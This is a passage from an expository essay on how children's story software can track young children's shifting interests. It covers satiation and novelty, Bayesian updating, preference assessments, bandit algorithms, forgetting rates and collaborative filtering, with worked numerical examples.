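By session 3 the child would rather have a horse story, although she still likes trains more when she isn't tired of them. One horse story is enough to make her prefer trains again. But the software has mistaken her temporary boredom with trains for a lasting change in taste, so it is still giving her horse stories in session 7, when a train story would be worth twice as much to her.

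How long to rest a favourite depends on γ. After *n* sessions without trains, her satiation has fallen to γⁿ of its starting level. With γ = 0.5, it halves every session and falls to about 6% after four. With γ = 0.8, it takes about three sessions to halve and more than twelve to reach 6%. Liu and colleagues illustrate their model with both values, and either could be right for a particular child and story. Designers can't look up how long a four-year-old needs away from a train story, so the software has to try a break and check whether she returns to it.

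In this model, the child's underlying liking, *b*, never changes. If her interest in trains doesn't recover after a long break from them, satiation alone can't explain it, and her underlying liking has probably fallen.

Liu and colleagues also prove that when all the options are equally good and lose their appeal at the same rate, the best policy is to give whichever is currently most enjoyable, which means going through them in turn. A child who likes trains, horses and ships equally might therefore ask for a different one every session and still be consistent, but software that looks for a single favourite would record a string of switches. When the options differ, it is sometimes better to let the favourite rest a little longer, even though it is already the most enjoyable choice, because the child will enjoy it more next time.

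The model cannot represent a young child who enjoys a story more with each telling, because satiation can only lower enjoyment. It also measures time in steps rather than days, so a week's holiday between two sessions counts as no more rest than a single night.

### How much one pick should count

Software can use Bayes' rule to combine a child's pick with its earlier estimate of what the child wants. The illustrative example below takes 42%, 21% and 7% from Gao and Sloutsky's coin game, which measured something rather different from story requests. The other numbers are assumptions.

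Before the request, the software gives a 10% chance that the girl's interest has moved from trains to horses. If it has moved, she picks horses 80% of the time. If it hasn't, novelty alone still leads her to pick horses 42% of the time. After one pick, the probability that her interest has moved is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.42) = 0.080 / 0.458 ≈ 17%

For an adult, whom novelty draws only 7% of the time, the same pick gives

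0.080 / (0.080 + 0.90 × 0.07) = 0.080 / 0.143 ≈ 56%

A system tuned on adults would conclude from one request that the child has probably changed her mind, but the chance that she has is closer to one in six.

A second pick of horses is stronger evidence if they have lost their novelty. With the 21% figure for the hidden animals, it then raises the probability from 17% to about 45%, compared with about 29% if the horses are still just as new. If she goes back to trains once the novelty has gone, the probability drops to about 5%.

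The starting probability that a child's interest will change matters at least as much as what she picks. A 10% chance of change per session suits an interest that lasts about ten sessions. An 11-month interest at two sessions a week spans about 95 sessions, so the chance that it ends in any one of them is closer to 1%. From 1%, one horse request raises the probability of a change to only about 2%, and a second, after the novelty has worn off, raises it to about 7%. If there is good reason to think trains are the girl's main interest, the system should therefore require several horse requests before it treats that as doubtful.

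An average can also be wrong for individual children. In the coin game, about half of the four-year-olds mostly chose what was new and many of the others followed the coins, so 42% is too low for some children and too high for others. Software could instead estimate the figure for each child by counting how often she has picked something new and then not returned to it. If a child tries everything once, the software would give very little weight to a first pick.

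The calculation covers only two explanations, that her interest has moved or that horses attracted her because they were new. If she is tired of trains, she may pick horses well over 21% of the time even after they stop being new, in which case the 45% is too high. While she is still tired of trains, more horse requests won't show whether her interest has moved.

### Choices, free play and parents' reports

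A system or a researcher can use a preference assessment to offer the child a choice, or ask a parent, instead of waiting for the child to ask for something. The table shows how to run the assessment with six toys. The paired version follows *The effect of magnitude on the displacement of leisure items by edible items*, and the array and free-play versions follow *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia*.

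| Method | Procedure | Time for six toys |
|---|---|---|
| Paired choice | The child picks one of two toys and plays with it for 30 seconds. Every toy meets every other twice, once on each side. | 30 picks, or 15 minutes of play |
| Array without replacement | The child picks from all six and plays for 30 seconds. The experimenter then removes that toy, shifts the others along and asks again until none is left. | 6 picks, or 3 minutes a round |
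| Free play | All the toys stay out, and an observer times how long the child spends with each. | Usually 1 to 10 minutes |
| Parent report | A parent names the child's favourites or rates each toy or topic on a scale. | A few minutes, without the child |

Paired choice is slow because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of toys. Six toys make 15 pairs and eight make 28, and the child sees each pair twice. *Evaluation of a multiple-stimulus presentation format for assessing reinforcer preferences* (DeLeon and Iwata, 1996) compared paired choice with the array in seven participants. The array took less than half as long, and its rankings correlated moderately to highly with those from paired choice. But the array can fail to produce a clear order. *Toward Maximizing Assessment Efficiency* describes a case in which clinicians ran two rounds with six toys, could not tell which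 the child preferred, and had to follow up with 30 paired choices, which ranked bubbles first.

Verriden and Roscoe (2016), in *A Comparison of Preference-Assessment Methods*, repeated several kinds of assessment with six people, five of them autistic and one with a brain injury. Rankings from paired choice and the array were the most consistent when repeated, and those from free play were less so. One likely reason is that a child who spends all five minutes with the bubbles provides no information about the other toys. This may happen more often with younger children, who tend to persist with one thing.

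Free play can also be very short. *Evaluation of Free-operant Preference Assessment* reports moderate to high correlations between one-minute sessions and longer ones for six of eight participants. Children may also like free play better. In *The effects of preference assessment type on problem behavior*, Tung, Donaldson and Kahng found more problem behaviour during paired choice and the array than during free play, among people who tend to misbehave to get things. Verriden and Roscoe also saw consistently low levels in free play. Paired choice and the array both involve taking a toy away every 30 seconds, which would upset many two-year-olds.

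Verriden and Roscoe's second study compared a favourite from an earlier assessment with one from an assessment done just beforehand, and the two worked equally well as rewards. A change in ranking may therefore have little practical effect, because a child can still like an item a great deal after it slips from first place. The study was small and looked at rewards for simple tasks. A toy may also do no harm by telling yesterday's second-favourite story, but it probably will if it tells a story the child is sick of.

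A product can rarely run a full assessment. Fifteen minutes of paired choices would use up a whole session. If an app offered one pair per session, comparing six topics would take 15 sessions, and the earliest answers might be out of date by the end. It makes more sense to compare only the options in doubt. Comparing trains with horses takes one choice per session, and adding ships brings the total to three pairs. Some details of the assessment procedures are easy to copy. An app can swap the sides of two pictures, and a talking toy can vary which option it names first, so that a habit of choosing the left picture or the last option named isn't mistaken for a preference. Both should also accept "neither", because a forced choice ranks two stories even when the child wants no story.

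Children's choices from pictures may also be inconsistent from one session to the next. In *Shining a Light on the Challenging Behaviors of Adolescents with Comorbid Diagnoses*, four adolescents chose from pictured or written options in three sessions. Two were consistent across all three, one only between the last two, and one not at all. Designers of an app that offers pictures to four-year-olds should expect consistency to vary at least as much between children.

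Asking parents takes none of the child's time, and parents know about interests that never come up in a session. EBIP's *Preference Assessments*, a practical guide, advises checking in often with children who can talk well enough, and with parents or other practitioners when a child can't. But parents are better at broad judgements than at naming the current favourite. In Madhavan and Mani (2024), *The quality of caregiver–child interaction*, parents of children aged 24 to 30 months rated their child's interest in six categories, such as animals and vehicles, and chose a picture book of high interest to the child. The researchers then showed the child pairs of pictures from different categories and measured how long the child looked at each.

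Only 9 of 70 parents chose the book for the category their child looked at most, compared with about 12 expected from random guessing. Forty chose one of the child's top three, compared with 35 expected from guessing. Yet the parents' ratings on a seven-point scale did correlate with looking time across all six categories. Parents missed the top category partly because a child may look at her first and second categories for almost equal times. Designers will therefore probably learn more by asking parents to rate several topics than by asking for a single favourite.

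Looking time may also be a poor standard for judging parents' estimates of their child's interests. *An examination of measures of young children's interest in natural object categories* (Madhavan, Malem and colleagues) compared four measures of interest: parents' estimates, which stickers children chose, how long they looked at pictures, and how much their pupils widened. None of the four was significantly associated with any other. Either some of the measures are too unreliable to show a relationship, or they capture different parts of what people call interest. For example, a child could look longest at a strange animal, choose a car sticker, and talk mostly about food.

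A girl's request for a horse story, the ten minutes she spends listening to it, and her father's note that she loves horses are three kinds of evidence of what she wants. If software adds them into one score, the score doesn't show whether they agree. It is safer for the software to store them separately and to trust a new favourite more when at least two of them support it.

### What children say they will want later

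Asking the girl whether she will want trains again tomorrow may not give a reliable answer, because young children are bad at this question when their present state differs from their future one. *What will you want tomorrow* (Martin-Ordas and Atance, 2021) reviews experiments built on a task by Atance and Meltzoff. Children ate pretzels until they were thirsty, and then said whether they would like pretzels or water the next day. Most chose water, though children who had not eaten pretzels chose pretzels for the next day. When another researcher let thirsty children drink and then asked again, they went back to choosing pretzels. Children as old as 7 make this mistake, and some studies find it in older children and adults too.

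One explanation is that a thirsty child can't set her own thirst aside. Martin-Ordas and Atance tested another, that young children don't understand that thirst passes. In their experiment, 144 children aged 3 to 5 met an experimenter who preferred crisps to water. About half the children also heard that she had just eaten a bag of crisps and was very thirsty. The experimenter gave the children nothing salty. Those who heard that she was thirsty predicted she would want water the next day about as often as they predicted she wanted it right now, and five-year-olds did no better than three-year-olds. Children who heard nothing about thirst predicted crisps for the next day more often. Adults correctly predicted crisps. So at least part of the difficulty seems to be in understanding that wants come and go, and not only in setting aside the child's own thirst.

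Being tired of a story may have the same effect, although these experiments tested only thirst. If the girl has just heard four train stories and says she never wants another, she may be describing how she feels now. Four-year-olds are poor at predicting what they will want later, so the software should not delete its note about trains just because she said "never". It should skip train stories for today and ask her again after a break.

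Children also have trouble predicting what they will like much later in life. In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Children's Reasoning about Future Preferences*, Lee and Atance (2016) showed 3- and 4-year-olds pairs of things, such as Kool-Aid and coffee or picture books and newspapers. They asked some children which item they would like best when they were grown up, and others which item another child would like best when grown up. Only pairs in which the child currently preferred the child's item were counted. Children answering for themselves chose the adult item 18% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing, while those answering for another child chose it about 64% of the time. The children's mistakes about themselves apparently came more from their current preferences than from not knowing what adults like.

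Questions about the present or recent past are probably safer than questions about the future. Martin-Ordas and Atance describe an experiment in which children ate until they were full and then said whether they had been hungry before eating. Four-year-olds could answer correctly, but three-year-olds could not. "Did you like yesterday's horse story?" may therefore get a more useful answer from a four-year-old than "Will you want horses tomorrow?"

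### Testing a possible new favourite

A system can tell which of the four reasons explains the girl's horse request by offering her a short series of ordinary choices. Meanwhile, it should keep giving her the stories she asks for. It can wait to update her profile, which is the only thing in doubt.

1. Offer the new thing again. At the next session the toy offers horses or trains, and names trains last if it named them first before. If the horse request was chance, she will probably return to trains. If she picks horses while they are still new, the probability in the worked example rises from 17% to about 29%, so the profile should stay as it is.
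2. Rest the old favourite, then bring it back. The toy stops suggesting trains for three or four sessions, but tells a train story if she asks for one. It should fill the gap with several topics. If it tells only horse stories, she may tire of horses and go back to trains for that reason alone.
3. Remove the novelty. By the time trains return, she should have heard at least two horse stories, and the toy should present both options in the same way, without a new picture or sound for either. It can also add a third option that she has never had, such as ships. A child who is after novelty will tend to choose the ships, whereas one who now prefers horses has a reason to pass them over.
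4. Decide. If she picks horses over rested trains, the probability rises from 29% to about 61%, and one more such pick brings it to about 85%. If she picks trains instead, it falls to about 9%, and satiation or novelty is the better explanation for her original request.

The percentages in the last step hold only if the break from trains was long enough. If she gets over her boredom slowly, she may still be half tired of trains after four sessions, and she will seem to have switched. Offering trains again a few weeks later would catch that mistake. If she alternates between the two interests, she probably likes both, and her profile should include both.

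The whole test takes about six or seven sessions, or roughly three weeks for a child who plays twice a week. That is a reasonable amount of time for deciding whether to replace an interest that may have lasted months. It is too slow for a one-month fad of eight or nine sessions, which would be nearly over by the time the test finished. With a fad, the software does better to follow each request as it comes and never record the topic as a favourite in the child's profile.

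## Deciding what is worth learning and how fast to forget it

Six or seven sessions of careful choices can settle whether horses have replaced trains as a child's favorite, but a product can't run that test on everything a child might like. Its designers therefore have to decide which preferences the software should learn and how quickly it should lower the weight of old observations (its forgetting rate). Both decisions depend mainly on how long a preference lasts.

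### What the last session reveals about today

Suppose the software somehow knew exactly how much the girl liked trains in her last session. It still couldn't predict today's liking exactly, and a simple model shows how close it could get. In a first-order autoregressive process, each session's preference is a shrunken copy of the last one plus a random change:

x(t) = φ × x(t − 1) + w(t)

Here *x* is how far her liking for trains is above or below its long-run average, φ is the share of *x* that carries over to the next session, and *w* is a change that can't be predicted from the past. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) uses this model for rewards that change over time. The values of *x* in two sessions *h* apart have a correlation of φ^h. If *h* is the half-life, then φ^h = 1/2, so φ = 2^(−1/h).

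Let *V* be the variance of *x*, which stays the same from session to session. The part that carries over has variance φ²V, so the random change has variance (1 − φ²)V. Knowing the last session's preference perfectly therefore explains a share φ² of the variance in today's preference. Earlier sessions add nothing to this, because in this model they affect today's preference only through the last session's.

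| Half-life | Share carried over (φ) | Most that the last session can explain (φ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 0.50 | 25% |
| 3 sessions | 0.79 | 63% |
| 10 sessions | 0.93 | 87% |

The percentages slightly understate the value of personalisation. If a toy picks among several topics that are equally popular on average and whose appeal changes equally fast, choosing last session's favourite gives the child a share φ, not φ², of the extra enjoyment that knowing today's preferences perfectly would bring. With a half-life of one session, that share is half.

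Often, though, the alternative is a good default. Suppose the girl's enjoyment of train stories averages 5 out of 10 but was 8 in her last session, and the toy also has a funny animal story that nearly every child rates at 7. The best forecast of her enjoyment of a train story today is 5 + φ × 3, which is 6.5 if her preference has a half-life of one session and 7.4 if it has a half-life of three. With the one-session half-life, the toy should tell the animal story, even though she preferred trains last time. The better the default, the longer a preference has to last before it is worth learning. Her preference for trains needs a half-life of about 1.7 sessions to beat a default rated 7, and nearly four sessions to beat one rated 7.5.

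Software that repeats last session's score without shrinking it towards the average does worse. Its mean squared error is 2(1 − φ)*V*. When the half-life is one session, this equals *V*, the same error as always predicting the average.

The limit applies to preferences that fade in this way, but others change in a more regular pattern. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) shows that in KuaiRec, a public dataset for testing recommenders, even randomly chosen recommendations did better on Sundays than on Mondays. A girl who wants calm stories on school nights and adventures at weekends may seem to change her mind twice a week, although her preferences follow a weekly pattern. Long-standing interests also seem more likely to continue than new ones, so φ should probably rise with the age of an interest.

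### Knowledge that expires

To learn what a child likes, a toy must sometimes tell a story mainly to see how she reacts. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy use an example with two coins to show how a learning system can waste such tests. A player tosses one coin each turn and wins a dollar for heads. The player knows the first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails, and before each new turn there is a 99% chance that a fresh coin from the bag replaces it.

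Tossing the second coin once shows which kind it is, but that coin will almost certainly be gone by the next turn. So the player should always toss the first coin, which earns 99 cents a turn on average.

Thompson sampling, a popular method for bandit problems, earns at most 75 cents. Each turn it draws one plausible value for every option from its current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest draw. This works well with fixed coins because an uncertain option sometimes gets a high draw, and trying it reduces the uncertainty. Here the uncertainty comes back every turn. At least 49.5% of the time (0.99 × 1/2), the draw for the second coin is "always heads", which beats 0.99. The method therefore tosses the second coin about half the time, and wins only about 50 cents on average when it does.

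With more coins the loss can be much larger. If there are many replaceable coins and 99% of those in the bag always land tails, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents a turn. Versions that forget old results, through sliding windows or discounts, do not solve the problem. They still toss the second coin because they too use turns to learn things that will soon be out of date. In a toy, the first coin might be a story that children nearly always enjoy, and the second whichever character the child's friends were talking about that day.

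Liu, Kuang and Van Roy call the difference between the coins information durability, meaning how much an observation made now changes beliefs about future rewards. Their alternative, predictive sampling, takes it into account in four steps:

1. Using everything observed so far, generate one plausible future, in the form of an imagined sequence of rewards for every option from the next session onwards.
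2. Treat that future as fact, and work out what each option should be worth today.
3. Choose the option with the highest value today.
4. Observe the result, update the beliefs, and begin again with a new imagined future.

If a child's liking for trains changes slowly, an imagined future full of successful train stories implies that she probably likes trains now, and one full of failed stories implies that she probably doesn't. The estimate in step 2 then varies widely between imagined futures, so trains sometimes get the highest estimate and the toy tries them. If her liking changes quickly, an imagined future reveals little about what she likes now, and the estimate stays near the average. For the second coin, the estimate always lies between about 0.25 and 0.76, so predictive sampling never tosses it. When nothing changes, predictive sampling makes the same choices as Thompson sampling.

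Software that uses predictive sampling experiments less when preferences have a shorter half-life, and in the autoregressive model a formula gives the size of this effect. The following figures are for an option that the software has not yet tried, and they assume that the noise in one session's evidence has the same variance as the preference. The variance of predictive sampling's estimate is 13% of Thompson sampling's when the half-life is one session, 39% when it is three and 64% when it is ten.

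Liu, Kuang and Van Roy also simulated a choice between an option that averaged 0.65 and changed very fast, and one that averaged 0.55 and changed very slowly. Predictive sampling earned more reward than four other methods, including ones that used a sliding window or discounting. It chose the slow option less often than the other methods for changing rewards did, and mostly when that option's value was high. By analogy, if the girl usually likes a topic a bit less but her liking for it changes slowly, the topic is worth checking from time to time, because a period when she likes it more will last long enough to be useful.

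But predictive sampling requires each option's average, noise and speed of change, and nobody has measured these for young children's stories. It also assumes that rewards change on their own, whereas a toy's choices can make a child tire of trains or like them more. *Non-Stationary Contextual Bandit Learning via Neural Predictive Ensemble Sampling* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a version that avoids specifying the speeds by training neural networks to predict how rewards will change. It outperformed competing methods on two real recommendation datasets, one covering a week and the other two months. One child's sessions would be far too few to train such networks, so a toy would have to learn the speeds from many children.

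### The price of steady change

A mathematical result shows how well any learning system can do when preferences change by a limited amount. Researchers measure performance by regret, the total reward that a system loses compared with an all-knowing chooser who always takes whichever option is best at that moment. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit the change with a budget. At each session they take the largest change in any option's average reward, and the sum of these changes over all *T* sessions may not exceed *B*. With *K* options, the smallest regret that any system can guarantee in the worst case is of the order

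(K × B)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

The argument divides the T sessions into blocks of length Δ. In each block, one randomly chosen option is better than the rest by about ε = 1/√Δ, which is too little to detect reliably in Δ noisy observations. A system therefore loses about ε per session, or T/√Δ in total. Each new block uses up ε of the budget B, so the T/Δ blocks fit within it only if Δ is at least about (T/B)^(2/3). Substituting that length into T/√Δ gives a loss of about B^(1/3) × T^(2/3), and a fuller version of the argument adds the dependence on K.

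Dividing total regret by *T* gives a loss per session proportional to the cube root of K × B/T. To halve that loss, preferences would have to change eight times more slowly, or the software would have to choose among an eighth as many options. If a child's preferences keep changing at a steady rate, *B* grows in proportion to *T*, and the loss per session doesn't shrink to zero however long she uses the product. With fixed preferences it does shrink to zero, because total regret grows only with the square root of *T*.

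Besbes and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the bound. It forgets everything at regular intervals of

(K × ln K)^(1/3) × (T/B)^(2/3)

sessions. Suppose the girl plays 95 times in 11 months and chooses between trains and horses, picking her favourite 60% of the time. A switch moves each topic's rate by 0.2, so five switches make *B* equal to 1, and the formula gives a restart about every 23 sessions. With fifteen switches it would be about every 11. The method would also make nearly a fifth of its offers at random in the first case, to keep checking the alternative. These are rough guides, since the result describes how losses grow over long periods and does not fix the best interval for 95 sessions.

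The bound also doesn't determine which way of forgetting is best. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) proves that periodic resets, sliding windows and discounting all achieve the best possible order of regret under such a budget. Under other assumptions, the methods can perform differently. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) considers problems with at most one abrupt change, and proves that no window length achieves the best rate for a standard sliding-window method. A window short enough to drop misleading observations quickly also keeps discarding useful ones.

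### Windows and discounts

A sliding window counts only the most recent sessions. Suppose a child picks one of two topics each session, choosing her favourite 60% of the time, and the software treats the topic she picked more often within the window as her favourite. With a 5-session window, the software is wrong whenever she picks the other topic at least three times, which has a probability of about 32%. A 21-session window reduces this error to about 17%, but it takes longer to detect a change. The new favourite needs a majority of the window, which takes about 11 sessions with the long window and 3 with the short one.

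Which window is better depends on how long the new favourite lasts. The table shows the average share of sessions, from the switch until the new favourite ends, in which the software names the wrong favourite. It assumes one choice per session and a window that initially contains only choices of the old favourite.

| How long the new favourite lasts | Wrong with a 5-session window | Wrong with a 21-session window |
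|---|---|---|
| 8 sessions (one month at two a week) | 45% | 73% |
| 17 sessions (two months) | 38% | 58% |
| 95 sessions (11 months) | 33% | 25% |

For the two shorter likings, the long window is worse than having no profile, because guessing would be wrong only 50% of the time. The two windows do equally well when a liking lasts about 42 sessions, or roughly five months. A designer who tests only on children with lasting interests would choose the long window, which would fail during every fad.

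Exponential discounting lowers the weight of old sessions gradually. After each session the software updates its estimate of how often she picks trains:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × latest choice

The latest choice is 1 for trains and 0 for horses, and λ is between 0 and 1, with higher values making the software forget more slowly. A discount with λ = 10/11 gives an estimate with the same variance as a 21-session window, and λ = 2/3 matches a 5-session window. After a switch, the average estimate crosses the halfway point in about 7 sessions with λ = 10/11, compared with 11 for the 21-session window, and in about 2 sessions with λ = 2/3, compared with 3 for the 5-session window. However, 21 sessions after the switch, the λ = 10/11 discount still gives about 14% of the weight to choices made before it, while the 21-session window gives them none.

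### Letting the forgetting rate follow the uncertainty

A Kalman filter chooses the weight of each new observation from how uncertain the software is. It first shrinks the previous estimate towards the average, by the factor φ, to get a forecast. After the session it moves the forecast part of the way towards what the child did:

new estimate = forecast + k × (observation − forecast)

k = P / (P + R)

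*P* is the variance of the forecast's error, *R* is the variance of the noise in one session's evidence, *V* is the variance of the preference itself, and *k* is the Kalman gain. The update reduces the error variance to (1 − k)P. By the next session it becomes φ²(1 − k)P + (1 − φ²)V, because the preference has moved. If *R* and *V* both equal 1, *P* settles at √(1 − φ²).

| Half-life | Kalman gain | Variance the forecast explains | Limit with perfect knowledge |
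|---|---|---|---|
| 1 session | 0.46 | 13% | 25% |
| 3 sessions | 0.38 | 39% | 63% |
| 10 sessions | 0.26 | 64% | 87% |

With realistic noise and a half-life of one session, even the best use of the child's whole history explains only about an eighth of today's variance. The percentages match those for predictive sampling because, in this model, the future is exactly as informative about today as the past is.

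Software should forget a child's old choices faster than the preference itself fades, because newer choices come from a preference closer to today's. If a preference has a half-life of ten sessions, each new session multiplies the weight of old evidence by φ × (1 − k), or about 0.69, so the weight halves roughly every two sessions. If the evidence were four times as noisy, the software would need to average over more of it, and the weight would halve about every three and a half sessions.

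A Kalman filter also adjusts to gaps if its model counts time and not just sessions. Suppose the preference has a ten-session half-life and the girl goes away for five weeks, in which she would usually have ten sessions. The filter moves its estimate halfway back to the average, and the gain for her first session back rises from 0.26 to about 0.45. A window of the last five sessions would treat her earlier choices as if there had been no gap.

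### Detecting a switch and starting again

The filter suits gradual drift, but it responds to an abrupt switch with a series of partial corrections. The alternative is to keep everything until there is evidence of a change, then discard it and start again. *DARLING* (2026), a paper on learning in changing environments, describes this approach as a natural fit for rare, abrupt changes. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) treats the change detector as a separate part that designers can add to an ordinary bandit method. It points out that designers need to know the number of changes in advance to set the window for a standard sliding-window method, and nobody knows that number for a child.

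A detector can be as simple as a counter. It goes up by one when the girl picks something other than her recorded favourite and down by one when she picks the favourite, but never below zero. When it reaches a threshold, the software drops the old favourite and starts again. The average times below are for two topics and one choice per session.

| How often she picks her favourite | Threshold | Sessions to catch a switch | Sessions between false alarms |
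|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 2 or 3 | 110 |
| 70% | 4 | 8 | 115 |
| 60% | 4 | 12 | 41 |
| 60% | 8 | 30 | 330 |

When a child chooses consistently, the counter detects a change of favourite quickly and is rarely wrong. If she picks her favourite only 60% of the time, then at two sessions a week a low threshold raises a false alarm about every five months, while a high one takes nearly four months to catch a real switch. Satiation would cause more false alarms than the table shows, because a child who is tired of trains chooses other things several times in a row.

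More elaborate detectors can be slower still. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) says that an earlier method for detecting changes in users' preferences needs a lot of data before it works and serves people poorly until then. Any detector also depends on what the software still offers. If the toy stopped suggesting ships months ago, it can't detect from the girl's choices that she has come to like them.

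### Forgetting only what has changed

Restarting discards more than necessary. A girl who switches from trains to horses may still want short stories with a happy ending, and a system that forgets everything has to learn that preference again.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes software that forgets selectively. The software uses a set of features to predict how much a person will like each option, and tracks its uncertainty about each combination of features. It also keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each person. When an error is larger than that average, the software lowers its confidence about the features of the option it misjudged, which makes it more likely to try similar options. Its confidence about unrelated features stays the same.

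The researchers tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated replies from 21 language models. After training the software, they reversed some people's ratings, so that the reply each of them had rated best became the worst. The scores are average ratings from 0 to 1, and half the people had their ratings reversed unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
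| Selective forgetting | 0.641 |
| Updating, but always choosing the option with the best prediction | 0.601 |
| Best sliding window | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Never updating | 0.541 |
| Never updating, with three quarters of people reversed | 0.480 |

In the last row, random choice scored 0.537, so using an outdated profile was clearly worse than using none. When nobody's ratings changed, selective forgetting scored 0.681 and the simple updating method scored 0.684, so selective forgetting barely lowered the score.

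The test is an imperfect match for the girl because it reversed all of a person's ratings instead of changing one taste and leaving the others alone. It therefore doesn't directly show that the software keeps what is still true of one person. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy also prove that the error average responds to a shift within a single interaction. With a four-year-old, it would respond just as fast to a misheard word or a passing whim.

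Any method that learns from feedback will lag behind changes in preference to some degree. In *PREFER* (2026), a system that summarises product reviews according to what each reader cares about, a simulated reader's main concern shifted gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Both versions lagged behind, but the one that put some randomness into its selections recovered better, apparently because it kept showing material about both aspects. A toy that always tells the story it predicts a child will like best similarly risks getting stuck on an old favourite, because the child never gets a chance to show that she now prefers something else.

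*Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) describes a system that asks users what matters to them. This might suit a talking toy, but the paper assumes that what matters to a user never changes, and it lists this as a limitation.

Using two models is a simpler way to keep lasting preferences. A slow model stores the child's lasting interests and changes a little after each session, while a session model tracks what she wants this afternoon and resets when she stops playing. Suppose both start with a 10% estimate that she wants horses, the session model moves halfway towards each new choice, and the slow model moves 5% of the way after each session. Three requests for horses in one afternoon raise the session model's estimate to 89% but the slow model's to only 14.5%. A written note that she loves trains belongs in the slow model,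 so the toy can tell horse stories all afternoon and still start with trains next time.

Recommender engineers get a similar effect by leaving a trained model unchanged and feeding it the user's latest actions. *Situating Recommender Systems in Practice* (Schnabel, Wan and Yang, 2022) distinguishes this from retraining, which is so expensive on large platforms that companies may do it only every few days or weeks. Of the 223 recommender papers from 2016 to 2021 that it surveys, only a handful explain how to retrain a model cheaply on new data, and a small but steady share explain how to update recommendations without retraining. A designer who adopts a published recommender for a children's app should therefore check that it can respond to a choice the child made a minute ago.

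### Learning from other children

One child produces too little data for a toy to learn her preferences quickly, but thousands of children use the same product. Collaborative filtering recommends to one person what similar people liked. If many four-year-olds who liked trains went on to like diggers, the toy can suggest diggers to a girl who likes trains before she asks for one.

Using one person's ratings to choose for others is riskier when preferences change. Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz (2021), in *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments*, model users who belong to groups and sometimes move from one group to another. If the software doesn't detect that a user has moved, it keeps using that person's ratings to choose for the rest of the old group. Their method regroups everyone at regular intervals. Between regroupings, it tests for users who have moved and stops using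 their ratings.

A simulation used film ratings from 247 people to evaluate the regular regrouping without the extra tests. It ran for 600 rounds, and each person's taste for action and romance could change every 100 rounds.

| Rounds between restarts | Total reward per person |
|---|---|
| 50 | 316.7 |
| 100 | 325.7 |
| 200 | 278.2 |
| 300 | 278.6 |
| 600 (no restart) | 137.4 |

The best restart interval matched the pace at which tastes changed, and restarting too often did much less harm than restarting too rarely. The experiment may overstate the benefit of restarts, because every user's taste could change at the same moments. Children's tastes change at different times, so no single restart date would suit them all. The model also never recommends the same item twice, which suits films better than a story that a child wants every night.

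*Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) includes a method that groups users by their estimated preferences while it is still learning those preferences. It uses answers from everyone in a user's group to decide which two options to ask the user to compare next. A toy could choose its next pair of stories the same way.

Children with unusual preferences gain least from pooling data across users. The guarantee that Huleihel and colleagues prove weakens as the rarest type of user gets rarer, because one of its main loss terms is proportional to 1/√ν, where ν is the share of users in the rarest type. If that type makes up 1% of children instead of 25%, the term is five times as large.

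Starting from a group's preferences can slow the software's learning about an unusual child. Suppose a boy prefers washing machines to dinosaurs, but 98% of the children in his group prefer dinosaurs, so the software starts with odds of 49 to 1 against his preference. He picks washing machines 70% of the time. To be 95% sure of his favourite, the software needs him to pick washing machines nine more times than dinosaurs, which takes about 22 sessions on average, compared with about 10 from even odds. The average result across all children would still look excellent, because the software is right from the first session about those who prefer dinosaurs.

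Some children's preferences also change unusually slowly or quickly. Autistic children may have exceptionally persistent interests, and software that forgets at the average child's rate would keep dropping topics they still love. If a child's interests change faster than average, the same software would keep bringing up topics the child no longer likes.

Pooling data on how quickly children's preferences change is probably safer than pooling their favourites. The girl may switch topics only a few times a year, too few to estimate a half-life, but a thousand children supply thousands of switches. Software can start with the typical half-life for a kind of preference and adjust it to her. The influence of the group's favourites should fall with each session, and faster when they predict a child's choices poorly, so that the boy doesn't need 22 sessions for his own choices to outweigh other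 children's.

### What to learn, what to offer and what to leave to the child

A preference is worth learning if it will probably last at least twice as long as the software needs to learn it, because the profile then fits the child at least half of the time. With two options, the preference would have to last about 5 sessions for a child who picks her favourite 90% of the time, 20 sessions for one who picks it 70% of the time, and 80 for one who picks it 60% of the time. At two sessions a week, 80 sessions take more than nine months, so for the least consistent children only a main interest can last long enough, and some main interests don't. A child's preferred story length and tolerance for suspense may also last long enough, but the studies of children's interests did not measure them.

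A lasting preference is worth acting on only if the learned choice also beats the default. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) gives the example of a cautious streaming service that recommends comedies only to users whose estimated liking for them is high and has a narrow margin of error. A toy can follow the same rule, telling a train story unprompted only if even a pessimistic estimate of the child's liking puts it above the story that nearly every child enjoys.

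When preferences change too fast to learn, the software can offer a varied menu. Suppose it estimates a 40% chance that a girl wants trains today, 25% for horses, 15% for ships and 20% for everything else. A single guess of trains would be right 40% of the time, while a menu of all three would include what she wants 80% of the time. Offering horses and ships also lets the software detect when she starts to like them more. The menu should be short, particularly if the toy reads it aloud, and should include one option from outside her profile.

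Sometimes a menu won't help either, because the child's wishes are too scattered or she wants something the software would never have listed. Then it is better to ask her, since her answer is not limited by how well her past preferences predict her present ones. In the autoregressive model, one answer today explains half of the variance in today's preference, even if the noise in the answer is as large as that variance. Perfect knowledge of the last session explains less than half whenever the half-life is under two sessions, so even an answer that noisy is then more useful. A four-year-old can answer "What shall the story be about?", and an 18-month-old can point to a picture or hand over a toy horse.

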